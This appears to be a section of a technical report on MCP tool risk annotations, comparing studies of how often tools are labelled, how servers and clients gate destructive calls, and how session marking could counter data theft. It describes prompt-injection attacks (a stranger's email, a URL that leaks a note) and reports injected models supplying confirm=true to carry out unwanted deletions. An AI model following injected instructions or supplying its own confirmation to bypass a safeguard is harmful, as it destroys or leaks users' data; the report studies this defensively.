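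A client may lack an accurate label because the tool's author never set the hints, made a mistake or lied. For example, putting `readOnlyHint: true` on `delete_note` is a mistake if the author copied it there by accident and a lie if the author did it to avoid a prompt. Counting labels measures only how often they are missing. Comparing labels with code would find false ones but wouldn't separate mistakes from lies, because the label looks the same in both cases.

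### Three counts of labelled tools

The largest count comes from *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), which used a snapshot of the official MCP registry taken on 27 July 2026. The registry then held 18,688 distinct servers. About half had no internet address, and the researchers left those out because testing them would have meant running other people's code. They asked each of the remaining 9,234 for its tool list, without logging in. Just over half (4,838) returned at least one tool, and nearly all the others failed to connect. The researchers collected 98,291 tools this way and did not call any of them.

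Of these tools, 74.0% have at least one of the four hints and 61.7% have all four. One publisher, pipeworx-io, raises both figures substantially. It accounts for 1,274 of the servers and 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), and every one of its tools has all four hints. Without this publisher, 52.8% of tools have at least one hint and 30.3% have all four.

A tool picked at random from these servers has a 74.0% chance of having a label. The 52.8% figure is a better guide to how often authors label their tools, because it doesn't count one publisher's decision 44,227 times.

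Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the 7,258 active ones that run on the user's own machine and are published through npm, a package service for JavaScript. Afsar tried to start each server once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Of the 400, 195 started, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations.

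Afsar also found that each of the 194 servers offering any tools labelled either all of them (72 servers) or none (122 servers). An earlier, unreleased run found four partly labelled servers, but Afsar calculates that such servers probably make up no more than about 1.5% of this population.

This all-or-none pattern supports the complaint behind Codex's unmerged pull request, that a missing label is little evidence of what a tool does. But it doesn't support the proposed fix of letting unlabelled tools run, because if a server has no labels, its deletion tools are unlabelled too.

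The smallest of the three datasets has the fewest labels. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) ranked MCP projects on GitHub by stars and screened them by hand until they had 100 servers. They connected to each one and recorded its tool list. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools used the annotations field.

| | Remote census | Random local draw | Popular GitHub servers |
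|---|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose servers | All remote servers in the registry that answered | Random npm servers that started | Most-starred projects, after screening |
| Date | 27 July 2026 | August 2026 | Published July 2026 |
| Servers | 4,838 | 195 | 100 |
| Tools | 98,291 | 2,766 | 1,856 |
| What counts as labelled | At least one of the four hints | Any annotations | Any use of the annotations field |
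| Tools with labels | 74.0%, or 52.8% without pipeworx-io | 41.2% | 17.5% |

Part of the gap between remote and local servers may come from directory requirements. Anthropic and OpenAI require labels in their directories, and Anthropic's mainly lists remote servers, so developers of remote servers have had more reason to add labels.

The low figure for popular servers is more surprising, since one might expect well-known projects to be better maintained. Projects with many stars are often older, so some may have been written before MCP introduced annotations in March 2025. The count may also be older than the other two. Shi, Fu and colleagues searched a vulnerability database in February 2026, and if they collected the tool lists at about the same time, their count is half a year older than Afsar's.

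Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. Afsar ran the same test on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers. Sixteen of them started, and 41.5% of their tools had no annotations. That set was better labelled than the random draw, while the popular GitHub servers were much worse. Afsar's explanation is that hand-picked sets are full of reference servers, which tend to have annotations.

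Chance also affects these percentages more than you might expect from a sample of thousands of tools. When servers label all their tools or none, each server is effectively one observation, and a large one can change the total substantially. The largest server in Afsar's sample offered 300 tools, almost 11% of the total, so the percentage of unlabelled tools would shift by nearly 11 points if its author changed policy. Counting servers instead of tools avoids this problem. In Afsar's sample, 37% of servers had labels, with a margin of error of about seven points either way.

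All three counts weight every tool equally, no matter how often people use it. A user who connects only to a few large companies' servers could therefore see labels on almost every call, or on almost none.

### What the labels add

Each of the four hints can be true, false or missing, which allows 81 combinations, and Trofimov and Novikov found 66 of them in use. They found that 39.9% of the tools were labelled read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. For a client that follows the schema, the last three labels add no information to `readOnlyHint: true`, because they either don't apply to a read-only tool or repeat the default.

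This combination is pipeworx-io's template. Excluding that publisher's tools, the combination's share drops to 7.3%, and the largest group is tools with no label (47.2%).

Even `destructiveHint`, the field most directly about risk, rarely adds information. Servers set it on 65.8% of tools, but mostly on tools they also mark read-only, where it doesn't apply. It applies on only 12.9% of tools, and 3.1% of tools declare a destructive operation. Excluding pipeworx-io changes these two figures only slightly, to 11.7% and 3.2%.

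By subtraction, about 9.8% of tools are labeled as able to change things but not destroy them. Among the values that apply, reassurances therefore outnumber warnings by about three to one. An author who knows the protocol's defaults has little reason to write a warning, so this ratio doesn't mean that authors are hiding danger.

The 3.1% leaves out destructive tools that have no hints, so it isn't the share of all tools that are destructive. In the 40 repositories that Yao and colleagues checked in full, 21% of tools were destructive by their broad definition. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure mislabelling, because the samples contain different servers and much of the gap may come from missing hints rather than false ones.

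Some evidence suggests that labels distinguish between tools. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% used more than one combination of hints. The differences were usually modest, and in the median server the most common combination covered 79.4% of the tools. A server with four lookup tools and one deletion tool would show a similar pattern whether its author labelled the tools carefully or a program assigned the labels from the tools' names.

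Software can also add labels that nobody chose. In ToolUniverse, a toolkit whose code appears on a Harvard lab's website, the base settings mark a tool as read-only and non-destructive, and developers can override them for particular types of tool. This suits a toolkit made up mostly of database lookups. But if a developer adds a tool that writes data and forgets the override, the tool gets a false read-only label. It would look better than an unlabelled tool in a count of labels, although a client that follows the defaults for missing labels would handle the unlabelled tool more safely.

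### Descriptions compared with code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best large study of whether servers describe their tools truthfully. It compared each tool's name, argument schema and written description with its code, but didn't examine the four hints.

Their program, DCIChecker, works as follows:

1. It finds the tools in a server's source code and extracts their descriptions.
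2. For each tool, it collects the function that runs when a client calls the tool, then follows calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It also lists sensitive operations, such as deleting files or sending data over the network.
3. A language model receives the description and the code and judges whether they are consistent.
4. The same model receives them again with a prompt that asks it to look for inconsistencies.
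5. If the two answers differ, a further prompt asks the model to weigh both explanations and decide.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate because the wording of the question strongly affects the answer. In a test on 400 tools that people had also judged, the prompt about consistency found only 47% of the inconsistent tools. The prompt about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were consistent.

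The researchers ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python and found 1,907 inconsistent tools, or 9.93%. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to check, the rate was 11.2%. Thirty-five percent of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool.

The true rate is probably slightly higher. The 400 tools consisted of 200 that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and people found eight mistakes in the first group and five in the second. At the second group's error rate, DCIChecker would have missed roughly 380 inconsistent tools among the 15,100 or so that it passed in the full study. Correcting for both kinds of mistake gives about 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with descriptions. DCIChecker would then find about 83% of inconsistent tools, rather than the 97% that the researchers report from their evenly split sample. Both corrections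 are rough because they rely on only five misses.

Most of the inconsistencies have little bearing on risk labels. The most common kind, at 35.4% of cases, was a description of something the code didn't do. For example, if `list_notes` is described as also searching the user's archive but doesn't, a read-only label on it is still true.

Undeclared side effects matter more. They were the main fault in 24.8% of cases, or about 2.5% of all the tools. This category includes undeclared changes to stored data, data leaks and excessive resource use, so undeclared changes alone were the main fault in fewer than 2.5% of tools. Some tools with a different main fault also made undeclared changes. For example, one tool was described as running database queries "safely", but its code ran any SQL statement and saved the result.

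The researchers give the example of a weather tool that also records which city the user asked about and updates the user's profile. The tool's developer could easily mark it read-only in good faith, because for the user it only looks up the weather, but the label would be false under the schema's definition.

A tool can also have an inaccurate description and accurate hints. One tool in the study was described as only echoing a message, but it added a secret key to its reply. It changed nothing and contacted no outside system, so an author could truthfully label it read-only and closed-world. Conversely, a `delete_note` tool with an accurate description and a false read-only label would pass DCIChecker's test. The share of false hints could therefore be higher or lower than the 9.93%.

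More than a tenth of the descriptions were wrong, which weakens the argument that clients inferring labels can rely on honest developers to keep descriptions accurate. Hints could be less accurate than descriptions, since a wrong hint doesn't stop the server from working. They could also be more accurate, because `readOnlyHint` makes one simple claim, while a paragraph of description makes several.

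Shi, Zhang and colleagues don't try to separate lying from error, and they note that outdated documentation can cause an inconsistency. Their results suggest that habits play a large part. Just 183 servers, each with at least three inconsistent tools, produced 60% of the cases. In servers with more than one inconsistent tool, two-thirds of those tools had the server's most common type of fault. The researchers suggest that shared templates and writing habits are one reason.

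*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 10,240 servers, also compared descriptions with code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its method and found that it caught 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools in their sample of 400, while DCIChecker caught 192. That comparison favoured DCIChecker, because those 192 tools were in the sample as a result of DCIChecker flagging them. In a fairer test, on 280 inconsistent tools that the researchers had constructed, DCIChecker caught 263 and the rebuilt method caught 112. DCIChecker also caught 39 of the 40 constructed tools that made undeclared changes to stored data, which suggests that a similar program could check read-only labels.

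### Evidence on the hints themselves

No published study appears to have checked all the hints in a broad sample of servers against code or behaviour. Trofimov and Novikov state that their census covers what servers declare, and that comparing this with how the tools behave would require analysing the implementations.

The closest available measure comes from Yao and colleagues. Their figures imply that roughly 5.4% of the destructive tools their extractor flagged had a reassuring label and no confirmation step, rising to at least 10.6% once they added the tools it had missed. These percentages include both mistaken and deliberately false labels. They also include some disagreements over what "destructive" means, so a few of the labels may have been right.

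That figure is also the share of destructive tools that have a reassuring label. The share that matters to a client deciding whether to trust a label is the share of reassuring labels that are false, which can be very different. Suppose a collection includes 200 destructive tools, and authors have wrongly marked 10 of them, or 5%, as read-only. Those 10 mistakes make 2.5% of the read-only labels false if the collection has 400 such labels in total, but 20% if it has only 50.

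*MCPBench*, from the Council for the Safety of AI (CSOAI), tests whether a model can tell if a tool's behaviour matches its declared contract, including its hints. In one case, a tool called `ensure_dir` does nothing when the folder it is asked to create already exists, so the correct answer is that it conforms to `idempotentHint`. Because CSOAI wrote the cases itself, the benchmark can't show how many labels on real servers are false.

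### A study that could measure false labels

A study of the hints could combine methods that researchers have already used separately:

1. Draw servers at random, and limit how many can come from one publisher.
2. Connect to each server and record the hints it sends.
3. Match each tool to the code that runs when a client calls it.
4. Ask reviewers who can't see the hints to decide what each one should be, using written definitions.
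5. Run the tools marked read-only on disposable accounts, and compare the stored data before and after.

Researchers can match tools to code on a much larger scale than a study of false labels would require. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted about 1.3 million tools from the source code of MCP servers in seven programming languages. Their software also looked for the function that implements each tool. It couldn't do this for remote servers that publish no code, so a study of false labels would have to test those servers' tools by running them.

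Deciding on the correct label is harder, because people disagree even about simple distinctions. For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a language model sorted tools by whether they act on the outside world or only observe and reason about it. Fourteen people then checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. If reviewers disagree on nearly a fifth of tools, a study's finding that 5% of labels are false may reflect the reviewers' judgement as much as tool authors' mistakes. The study would need to report clear errors, such as a read-only label on `delete_note`, separately from disputed cases, such as `destructiveHint: false` on `set_title`.

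Running the tools would settle some disputes but would miss many servers. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a system that starts MCP servers, calls their tools and records what happens. It completed basic scans of only 35 of 100 repositories. Its automatic exploration also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest writing or deleting, to avoid causing damage. A study of false labels would have to call those tools, because a tool named `delete_note` with a read-only label is exactly the kind of mismatch researchers would be looking for. They would need test accounts they could risk losing.

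The sample would also have to be fairly large. If reviewers checked 300 independent read-only labels and found no false ones, as many as 1% of all read-only labels could still be false. Labels on the same server aren't independent, because one author or template usually produced them all, so the sample would have to cover hundreds of servers.

Even a study of that size would mostly measure honest mistakes, because malicious servers are probably rare and a random sample might not contain any. Code alone seldom shows whether an author meant to mislead, unless it was written to hide what it does. Researchers could study deliberate mislabeling by collecting servers already known to be malicious and counting how many had false read-only labels. People who argue for ignoring labels assume that malicious authors will use them to avoid prompts, but nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

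## What each default rule does to unapproved deletions and to prompt volume

Client developers have to choose a default approval policy without knowing how many labels are false. Yao and colleagues combined destructive tools from real servers with the defaults of real clients to estimate what several policies would do. They needed both because the client can ask the user before it sends a call, and the server can ask after the call arrives if the client relays the question.

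### How servers guard destructive tools

The researchers took the 200 most-starred of the 17,554 public repositories in the official registry and drew 800 at random from the rest. They closely examined 366 of the tools that their extractor had flagged. They classed 269 of these as destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In the estimates, each randomly drawn repository counts for about 22, because it also represents repositories outside the sample.

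They sorted the tools into five tiers according to what the server does by default. The shares below include an allowance for destructive tools that the extractor missed.

| What the server does before the tool runs | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
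| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the client can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Asks the user, and refuses without an answer | 0.5% |

The server therefore has no confirmation step for an estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between labelled and unlabelled tools is much less certain, and the share with a label but no confirmation step could be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

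When the model can supply the confirmation itself, it usually does so through an extra argument such as `confirm=true`. discord-mcp's *Confirmation* describes a server for the chat service Discord that refuses destructive calls unless the agent passes such an argument and the operator has turned off a preview mode. But the operator turns that mode off only once, when starting the server, and from then on the server requires only the model's argument to carry out a deletion.

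This is weak protection against prompt injection. In all the injection runs on the test notes server, four of the five models made the unwanted deletion in 479 of 960 runs. These include the 180 deletions on the server that had only a label. In the rest, the server required a confirmation argument, which the models supplied themselves in 299 of 344 attempts. Each of the four agent-building libraries had between 105 and 126 deletions in 240 runs, so the choice of library made little difference. Stronger models might do better.

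Few servers really ask a person for approval. Harness' *Approvals and safety* describes one that asks through elicitation before every change and stops if it can't get an answer. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that use elicitation by default, in 19 of the 1,000 repositories they studied. If the client can't relay the question, only 38 of the tools refuse, 100 fall back on an argument the model can set, and 30 go ahead anyway.

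The protocol permits all of this. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires servers to handle a client that fails to process a question, but doesn't specify whether they should then refuse or proceed. The client declares with each request whether it supports elicitation, so the server can detect whether it can prompt the user, but not whether the client has already done so.

Some server authors assume that the client asks for approval before destructive tool calls. Yao and colleagues quote a server for QGIS, a mapping program, that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Visual Studio Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns server authors not to rely on this or assume that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval.

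### What clients do by default

On the client side, an AI coding agent read the source code of 25 applications and 16 agent-building libraries to trace how each handles an ordinary MCP call. A second agent from another vendor independently traced 20 of the 41 and reached the same result each time. The table separates applications that run in a terminal or code editor from the rest, mostly chat applications and workflow platforms.

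| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Terminal and editor applications | Other applications | Libraries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 3 | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Prompt | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Labels decide (Codex CLI) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A language model decides (Qwen Code) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A destructive label changed the outcome only in Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Including the libraries makes the total look worse than it is for users, because library developers deliberately leave approval to whoever builds the finished application. Twelve of the 16 libraries offer an approval option or a place to add one. The 25 applications are a better guide to what users experience, and their results differ greatly by type of application.

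Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, also found fairly cautious defaults in coding agents. They examined 40 agents and confirmed that 30 have a mode that skips some or all approvals, which users must turn on in 26 of them. They also confirmed that 29 have permission controls for MCP, active by default in 22. Some of these agents may not prompt the user, though, because a list of permitted tools also counts as a control.

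In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected 1,723 open-source applications from GitHub and had a language model classify them from their code and documentation. Of the 1,714 they could classify on this point, 638 (37.2%) had a step that holds a tool call until the user approves it. That looks close to the comparable figure from Yao and colleagues' much smaller sample, 8 of 25 applications (32%).

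However, Majeed and colleagues looked for an approval step in the code, while Yao and colleagues checked whether a fresh installation uses one. For example, the documentation for goose, an open-source agent, describes one mode that requires approval for every tool call and another that requires it only for riskier calls. But the default mode is "Completely Autonomous", in which goose can delete files without approval.

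The studies also seem to disagree about the desktop application 5ire. Majeed and colleagues cite it as an application that asks before each call, but Yao and colleagues record no approval step by default. The step may be optional, or the code may have changed between the two studies. In either case, 37.2% is probably too high an estimate of the share of applications that prompt a new user.

The most common arrangement in the larger survey, found in 40.0% of applications, was an activity log and a list of enabled servers or tools, with no approval step. A user of such an application chooses once whether to enable `delete_note`, and the model can then call it at any time without approval. Another 20.0% had neither an approval step nor a list.

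### Pairing each tool with each client

Yao and colleagues combined each of the 269 destructive tools with each client and worked out what would happen under default settings:

1. If the client prompts for that tool, the user decides.
2. If the client doesn't prompt but the server asks, the user decides as long as the question gets through. It does if the client shows elicitation requests or the server has its own channel, such as an approval web page.
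3. If the question can't get through and the server insists on an answer, the server refuses.
4. In all other cases, the call runs unapproved.

They put pairs that depend on Qwen Code's classifier in a category of their own.

If the notes server's `delete_note` had an accurate destructive label and no confirmation step, it would run unapproved in the 16 of the 25 applications (64%) that have no approval step. The measured figure for all the destructive tools, 60.7%, is only slightly lower because few servers ask for confirmation or refuse the deletion.

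That figure depends heavily on which clients are included. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, the share fell to 47.5%, almost exactly what one would expect if none of the seven let a destructive call through unapproved. The researchers classified those seven from documentation, not source code, but well-known products like these probably have many more users than most of the 25 open-source clients.

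The next table shows what would happen in the 25 open-source applications if everyone adopted a different rule. Here, "harmless" covers only tools that the extractor flagged as possibly destructive and the researchers then judged not to be destructive.

| Rule | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user gets a question |
|---|---|---|---|
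| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every client relays elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every client prompts unless the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless the user answers | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation changes very little, because most servers don't send a question for the client to show the user. Requiring every server to get an answer before it deletes anything prevents every unapproved deletion, but mostly by making the tools unusable. Across all 41 clients and libraries, that rule would block the call in 14.4% of pairs in which the user had just approved it in the client's own prompt, because the server has no way to detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting clients declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers would need to refuse only the calls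 that nobody has been asked to approve.

The label rule does far more to prevent unapproved deletions because it follows the protocol's cautious defaults, and so catches the large majority of unlabelled destructive tools.

### The trade-off for 100 destructive and 100 harmless pairs

This table shows how the label rule affects unapproved deletions and prompt volume, using 100 destructive pairs and 100 harmless ones as an example. The first two rows come from the study's measurements. The third follows from the second, because a client that skips the prompt for fewer tools can't let more deletions through or ask fewer questions. The last row is true by definition.

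| Rule | Destructive pairs that run unapproved, of 100 | Harmless pairs with a question, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 61 | 33 |
| Prompt unless labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5 | 83 |
| Prompt unless labelled read-only | 0 to 5 | 83 to 100 |
| Prompt for every call | 0 | 100 |

Switching from current defaults to the label rule would require approval for about 55 more destructive calls and add about 50 needless questions. Most of the benefit comes from prompting by default, not from the labels. Compared with prompting for every call, the label rule avoids 17 needless questions but lets 5 destructive calls run without approval.

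The averages also combine two groups of users whom the label rule would affect in opposite ways. In the 16 applications with no approval step, about 95 of 100 destructive pairs currently run unapproved, and users see almost no prompts. The label rule would cut the 95 to about 5 but add 83 needless prompts. In an application that now prompts for every call, such as Zed or Gemini CLI, the rule would remove 17 needless prompts but let 5 destructive pairs that now require approval run without it.

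The number of needless prompts depends on how many tool authors label their tools. If 80% of the harmless tools had a truthful read-only or non-destructive label, the same rule would prompt the user about 20 times instead of 83. People who want labels to decide when to prompt can reasonably point out that the needless prompts in the table result from missing labels, and that tool authors could reduce them without making any deletion less safe.

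### The destructive tools that still run

The remaining 5.4% are pairs in which the server has no effective confirmation step and the tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive. Some of these labels may be right, because the human annotators who checked a sample interpreted "destructive" more narrowly. Their interpretation would remove about 12% of the tools counted as destructive.

The true share is probably higher, because the researchers' extractor was most likely to miss destructive tools with mild names and reassuring labels, which the label rule would let run without approval. When Yao and colleagues added the missed tools they had found in their coverage check, the unapproved share across all 41 clients and libraries rose to at least 10.6%. This figure is a minimum because they assumed that any tool the extractor had never found at all had no label and would therefore trigger a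 prompt.

Both figures also assume that the server is honest, so people who want to ignore labels from untrusted servers can accept the study's numbers and still object to the rule. For servers whose authors mean well, the study shows that the rule would leave far fewer unapproved deletions than most open-source applications allow today.

### Skipping prompts for non-destructive tools

A client could skip the prompt only for read-only tools, as VS Code does, or also for tools labelled non-destructive. Only under the first rule would the client ask before running a tool like `add_note`.

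Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes a coding assistant that lets the user choose whether to automatically approve non-destructive writes through MCP. The setting is off by default. When it is on, deletions and deployments still need approval unless the user changes the setting for a particular tool. As its name suggests, the setting is for Salesforce's own MCP tools, so the company can correct any wrong labels.

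The stricter rule has an advantage for servers from strangers. Yao and colleagues note that it would also catch destructive tools wrongly labelled non-destructive, though it would prompt users more often. They don't say how many of the 5.4% are tools of this kind. It may be a large share, because "destructive" is much more open to interpretation than "read-only". For example, a tool's author could mark `set_title` non-destructive in good faith, but could hardly mark it read-only.

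The stricter rule would probably add only a modest number of prompts. In the census of remote servers, about a tenth of tools were labeled as able to change things but not destroy them. The extra prompts would also be about actual changes, which users have more reason to check than the reading of a list. The stricter rule therefore seems better for a server that nobody has vetted. The looser rule is reasonable for a trusted server, because an agent might add fifty notes in a session and the stricter rule would trigger a prompt for each one.

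### From pairs to calls

The one-for-one trade in the 100-pair example may not hold for actual calls, because each pair counts once no matter how often the tool runs or how many people use the client. Actual use is very uneven. *How are AI agents used?* found that software development accounts for 67% of published tools but 90% of server downloads, and downloads don't measure how often agents call a tool.

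Agents also read much more than they delete. According to Cosmic, a content-management company summarising Anthropic's research on agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, which would be 8 of every 1,000 calls. If the rates for pairs also held for calls, the label rule would prompt the user before about 4 more of those 8 than current defaults do, and before about 500 more of the other 992. That is over 100 needless prompts for each additional irreversible call the user gets to check. The user would have wanted most of the irreversible calls anyway.

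Labels are more useful with this mix of calls than they seemed earlier. Per 1,000 calls, they would avoid about 170 prompts compared with prompting for everything, and would let through an average of less than 0.5 irreversible calls.

These figures are rough, because "irreversible" is narrower than the study's definition of "destructive" and Anthropic's research wasn't limited to MCP tools. The 82.6% is also a poor guide to ordinary reads. Tools like `list_notes` are mostly absent from the harmless group because the extractor seldom flagged them, while harmless tools with an unnecessary destructive label are over-represented. The three counts of labels suggest that between 47% and 83% of ordinary tools are unlabelled, excluding pipeworx-io's tools. Even at 47%, a client following the label rule would ask about nearly half of all harmless reads.

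### Whether users read the extra prompts

Yao and colleagues measured whether a person gets the chance to refuse, not whether the person reads the prompt. Other research suggests that many people don't. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people, of whom only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found something similar on a larger scale. Of those who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The researchers suggest this may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions quickly.

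With more prompts, users would probably catch a smaller share of the unwanted deletions they are shown, but that share would have to fall a lot to cancel the benefit. Current defaults prompt the user in about 35 of 100 destructive pairs, and the label rule does so in about 94. If users now catch 80% of the unwanted deletions they are shown, they would need to catch only about 30% under the label rule to stop the same number.

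The greater danger is that users turn the prompts off. Docker's agent lets them do this from the prompt itself by pressing A, which switches to a mode where almost everything runs without asking. If half the users of the 16 applications without an approval step turned off the new prompts, about half of their destructive pairs would run unapproved. That is still better than 95%, but fewer prompts would probably have served most of those users better.

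Changing the options in the prompt may also help. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that lets users grant permission within set limits instead of choosing only between "Allow Once" and "Always Allow". Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

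## Whether a fixed label on one tool can describe its risk

A default rule determines whether to ask the user based on one tool at a time. Even if every server's author set all four hints honestly, the rule would sometimes give the wrong result, because the hints don't cover what the agent's other tools can do, whether an action can be undone, or what the particular call contains.

### Tools that are dangerous only in combination

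Suppose an agent has a tool called `search_emails`, which returns messages that match a query. The tool changes nothing, so `readOnlyHint: true` is correct. An agent with no other tools can do little harm with what it finds. The user then connects a second server that can send messages. A stranger emails the user an instruction to find the latest password reset message and forward it to the stranger's address. When a search returns this email, the agent reads the instruction and may follow it.

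In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He argues that people who mix tools can stay safe only by avoiding this combination. `search_emails` alone provides the first two. The user added the third by connecting another server, whose author had no way of knowing about the mailbox.

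The Model Context Protocol post also concludes that nobody can call `search_emails` safe or dangerous without knowing the agent's other tools. It describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Many clients have such a code tool built in, so a client that checks only the labels on MCP tools could miss the most dangerous part of the combination.

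Tools that can leak data can also be hard to spot. According to Willison, any tool that makes a web request can carry stolen data, even one that only loads an image. For example, an honest author would label a `fetch_page` tool read-only if it retrieves a page from an address the model supplies. But if an injected instruction gets the model to put the text of a private note into the address, the request sends the note to the attacker's server. VS Code and Codex's `writes` mode would both run that call without asking because the tool is correctly labeled read-only.

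### Marking a session after untrusted content arrives

A client can handle combinations by remembering what the agent has already read. The Model Context Protocol post quotes a reader of Willison's newsletter who suggested treating a session as "tainted" once it contains untrusted content, then blocking any action that could send data out or asking a person to approve it. A simple version looks like this:

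```
before each call:
  if the session is marked, and the tool can
  send data out or destroy data     -> prompt
  otherwise                         -> usual policy

after each call:
  if the result may contain text
  from outsiders                    -> mark the session
```

The trifecta covers only theft, so the part about destroying data is an addition to it. An injected instruction to delete the tax records needs only untrusted text and `delete_note`, not a way to send data out. The client should also cancel earlier approvals when it marks a session, because a user who approved `delete_note` for the whole session did so before the stranger's text arrived.

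In the following invented session, the user's notes contain only the user's own writing, and the usual policy runs every read-only tool.

| Call | Usual policy | With marking |
|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | run | run |
| `fetch_page`, for an article the user named | run | run, then mark the session |
| `list_notes` | run | run |
| `fetch_page`, with a note's text in the address | run | prompt |

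The second and fourth calls use the same tool with the same true labels. Only the session's history separates them.

The drawback is more prompts. An agent that reads thirty articles for a research task would prompt the user 29 times, nearly always for harmless requests. The client could avoid those prompts by waiting until the agent has also read private data, but a single call to `search_emails` usually brings in both private data and strangers' text. An agent that answers mail would therefore need approval for every reply. Many users would want to check replies before they are sent anyway, but they might not want to approve every web page the agent looks up while writing them.

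Marking also requires the client to know which tools read private data, which return outsiders' text and which can send data out. The four hints are a poor guide to this. Dumbris (2026), in *Deep Dive*, describes how MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and servers, could use existing hints to detect the trifecta. It would count tools that aren't read-only as access to private data, open-world tools as exposure to untrusted content, and open-world tools that write as a way to send data out. But `search_emails` and `list_notes` are read-only and return private data, so this method would miss them. It would also miss that `fetch_page`, another read-only tool, can send data out.

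### What `openWorldHint` combines

`openWorldHint` comes closest to describing the trifecta, but as Dumbris's *MCP Tool Annotations* points out, it combines reading untrusted input with sending data out. A client should handle these differently, because the time to be careful is after it reads untrusted input but before it sends data out.

| Tool | Returns outsiders' text | Can send private data out | `openWorldHint` |
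|---|---|---|---|
| `get_headlines`, from one fixed news site | yes | hardly | true |
| `send_email` | no | yes | true |
| `fetch_page` | yes | yes | true |
| `search_emails` | yes | no | disputed |

A client that reads `true` on the first three tools can't determine which precaution each one needs. If it always takes both, it will ask the user before fetching headlines in a marked session. The last row is a worse case because OpenAI's guidelines let an author label a tool closed-world if it stays within a private account, which includes a mailbox even though strangers write much of its content. A client that took the accurate `false` as a sign of safe content would not mark the session.

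The correct value can also depend on where the server runs. Suppose a developer writes a server for company wikis and sets `openWorldHint` to false because only employees edit the developer's own wiki. Another company installs the same server for a wiki that its customers can edit. The code and the label are the same, but this wiki contains text from outsiders. The developer couldn't have known this when writing the label, but an administrator at the second company would, so it makes sense for clients to let administrators override the hint.

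A March 2026 discussion in MCP's specification repository proposed separate hints for these meanings. According to Dumbris's *MCP Tool Annotations*, `egressHint` would mark tools that can send data outside, and `sensitiveHint` would mark tools that handle data such as credentials and financial records. A third hint, `reversibleHint`, would record whether someone can undo a tool's effects.

WebMCP, a neighbouring standard that lets websites offer tools to agents in the user's browser, has a separate label for incoming text. Chromium (2026) defines this label as meaning that a tool's output "may contain untrusted content", such as users' posts. Chrome (2026) advises developers to set such output apart before the model reads it, either by surrounding it with special markers or by encoding it in Base64, which represents data as plain letters and digits. It also advises them to tell the model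 to treat the output as data and never follow instructions in it. An attacker can get around the markers by guessing the closing one. Base64 prevents this but makes the text about a third longer. Chrome warns that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, so these methods reduce the need to ask the user before a risky call but don't remove it.

### Payments that repeat and bookings that remain

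A true label can mislead even without prompt injection. Trofimov and Novikov built their census of labels around a model of workflows that go wrong even though each tool works. The model separates what happened in the outside world from what the client observed. The client may observe that a call succeeded, that it failed, or neither.

In one example, an agent calls a tool to pay an invoice. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The client now has three ways to continue:

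- It can send the payment again, which pays the invoice twice if the first attempt worked.
- It can assume that the payment worked, which leaves the invoice unpaid if it didn't.
- It can ask for a refund, which may return money that nobody paid.

It could also wait, but then the job remains unfinished.

A correct `idempotentHint: false` is a warning against choosing the first option automatically, but it doesn't help with the other two. The client needs either a way to check whether the payment went through or an idempotency key. This key is an identifier that the client attaches to the payment and sends again with any retry, so that the server can recognise the repeat and return the original result without paying again.

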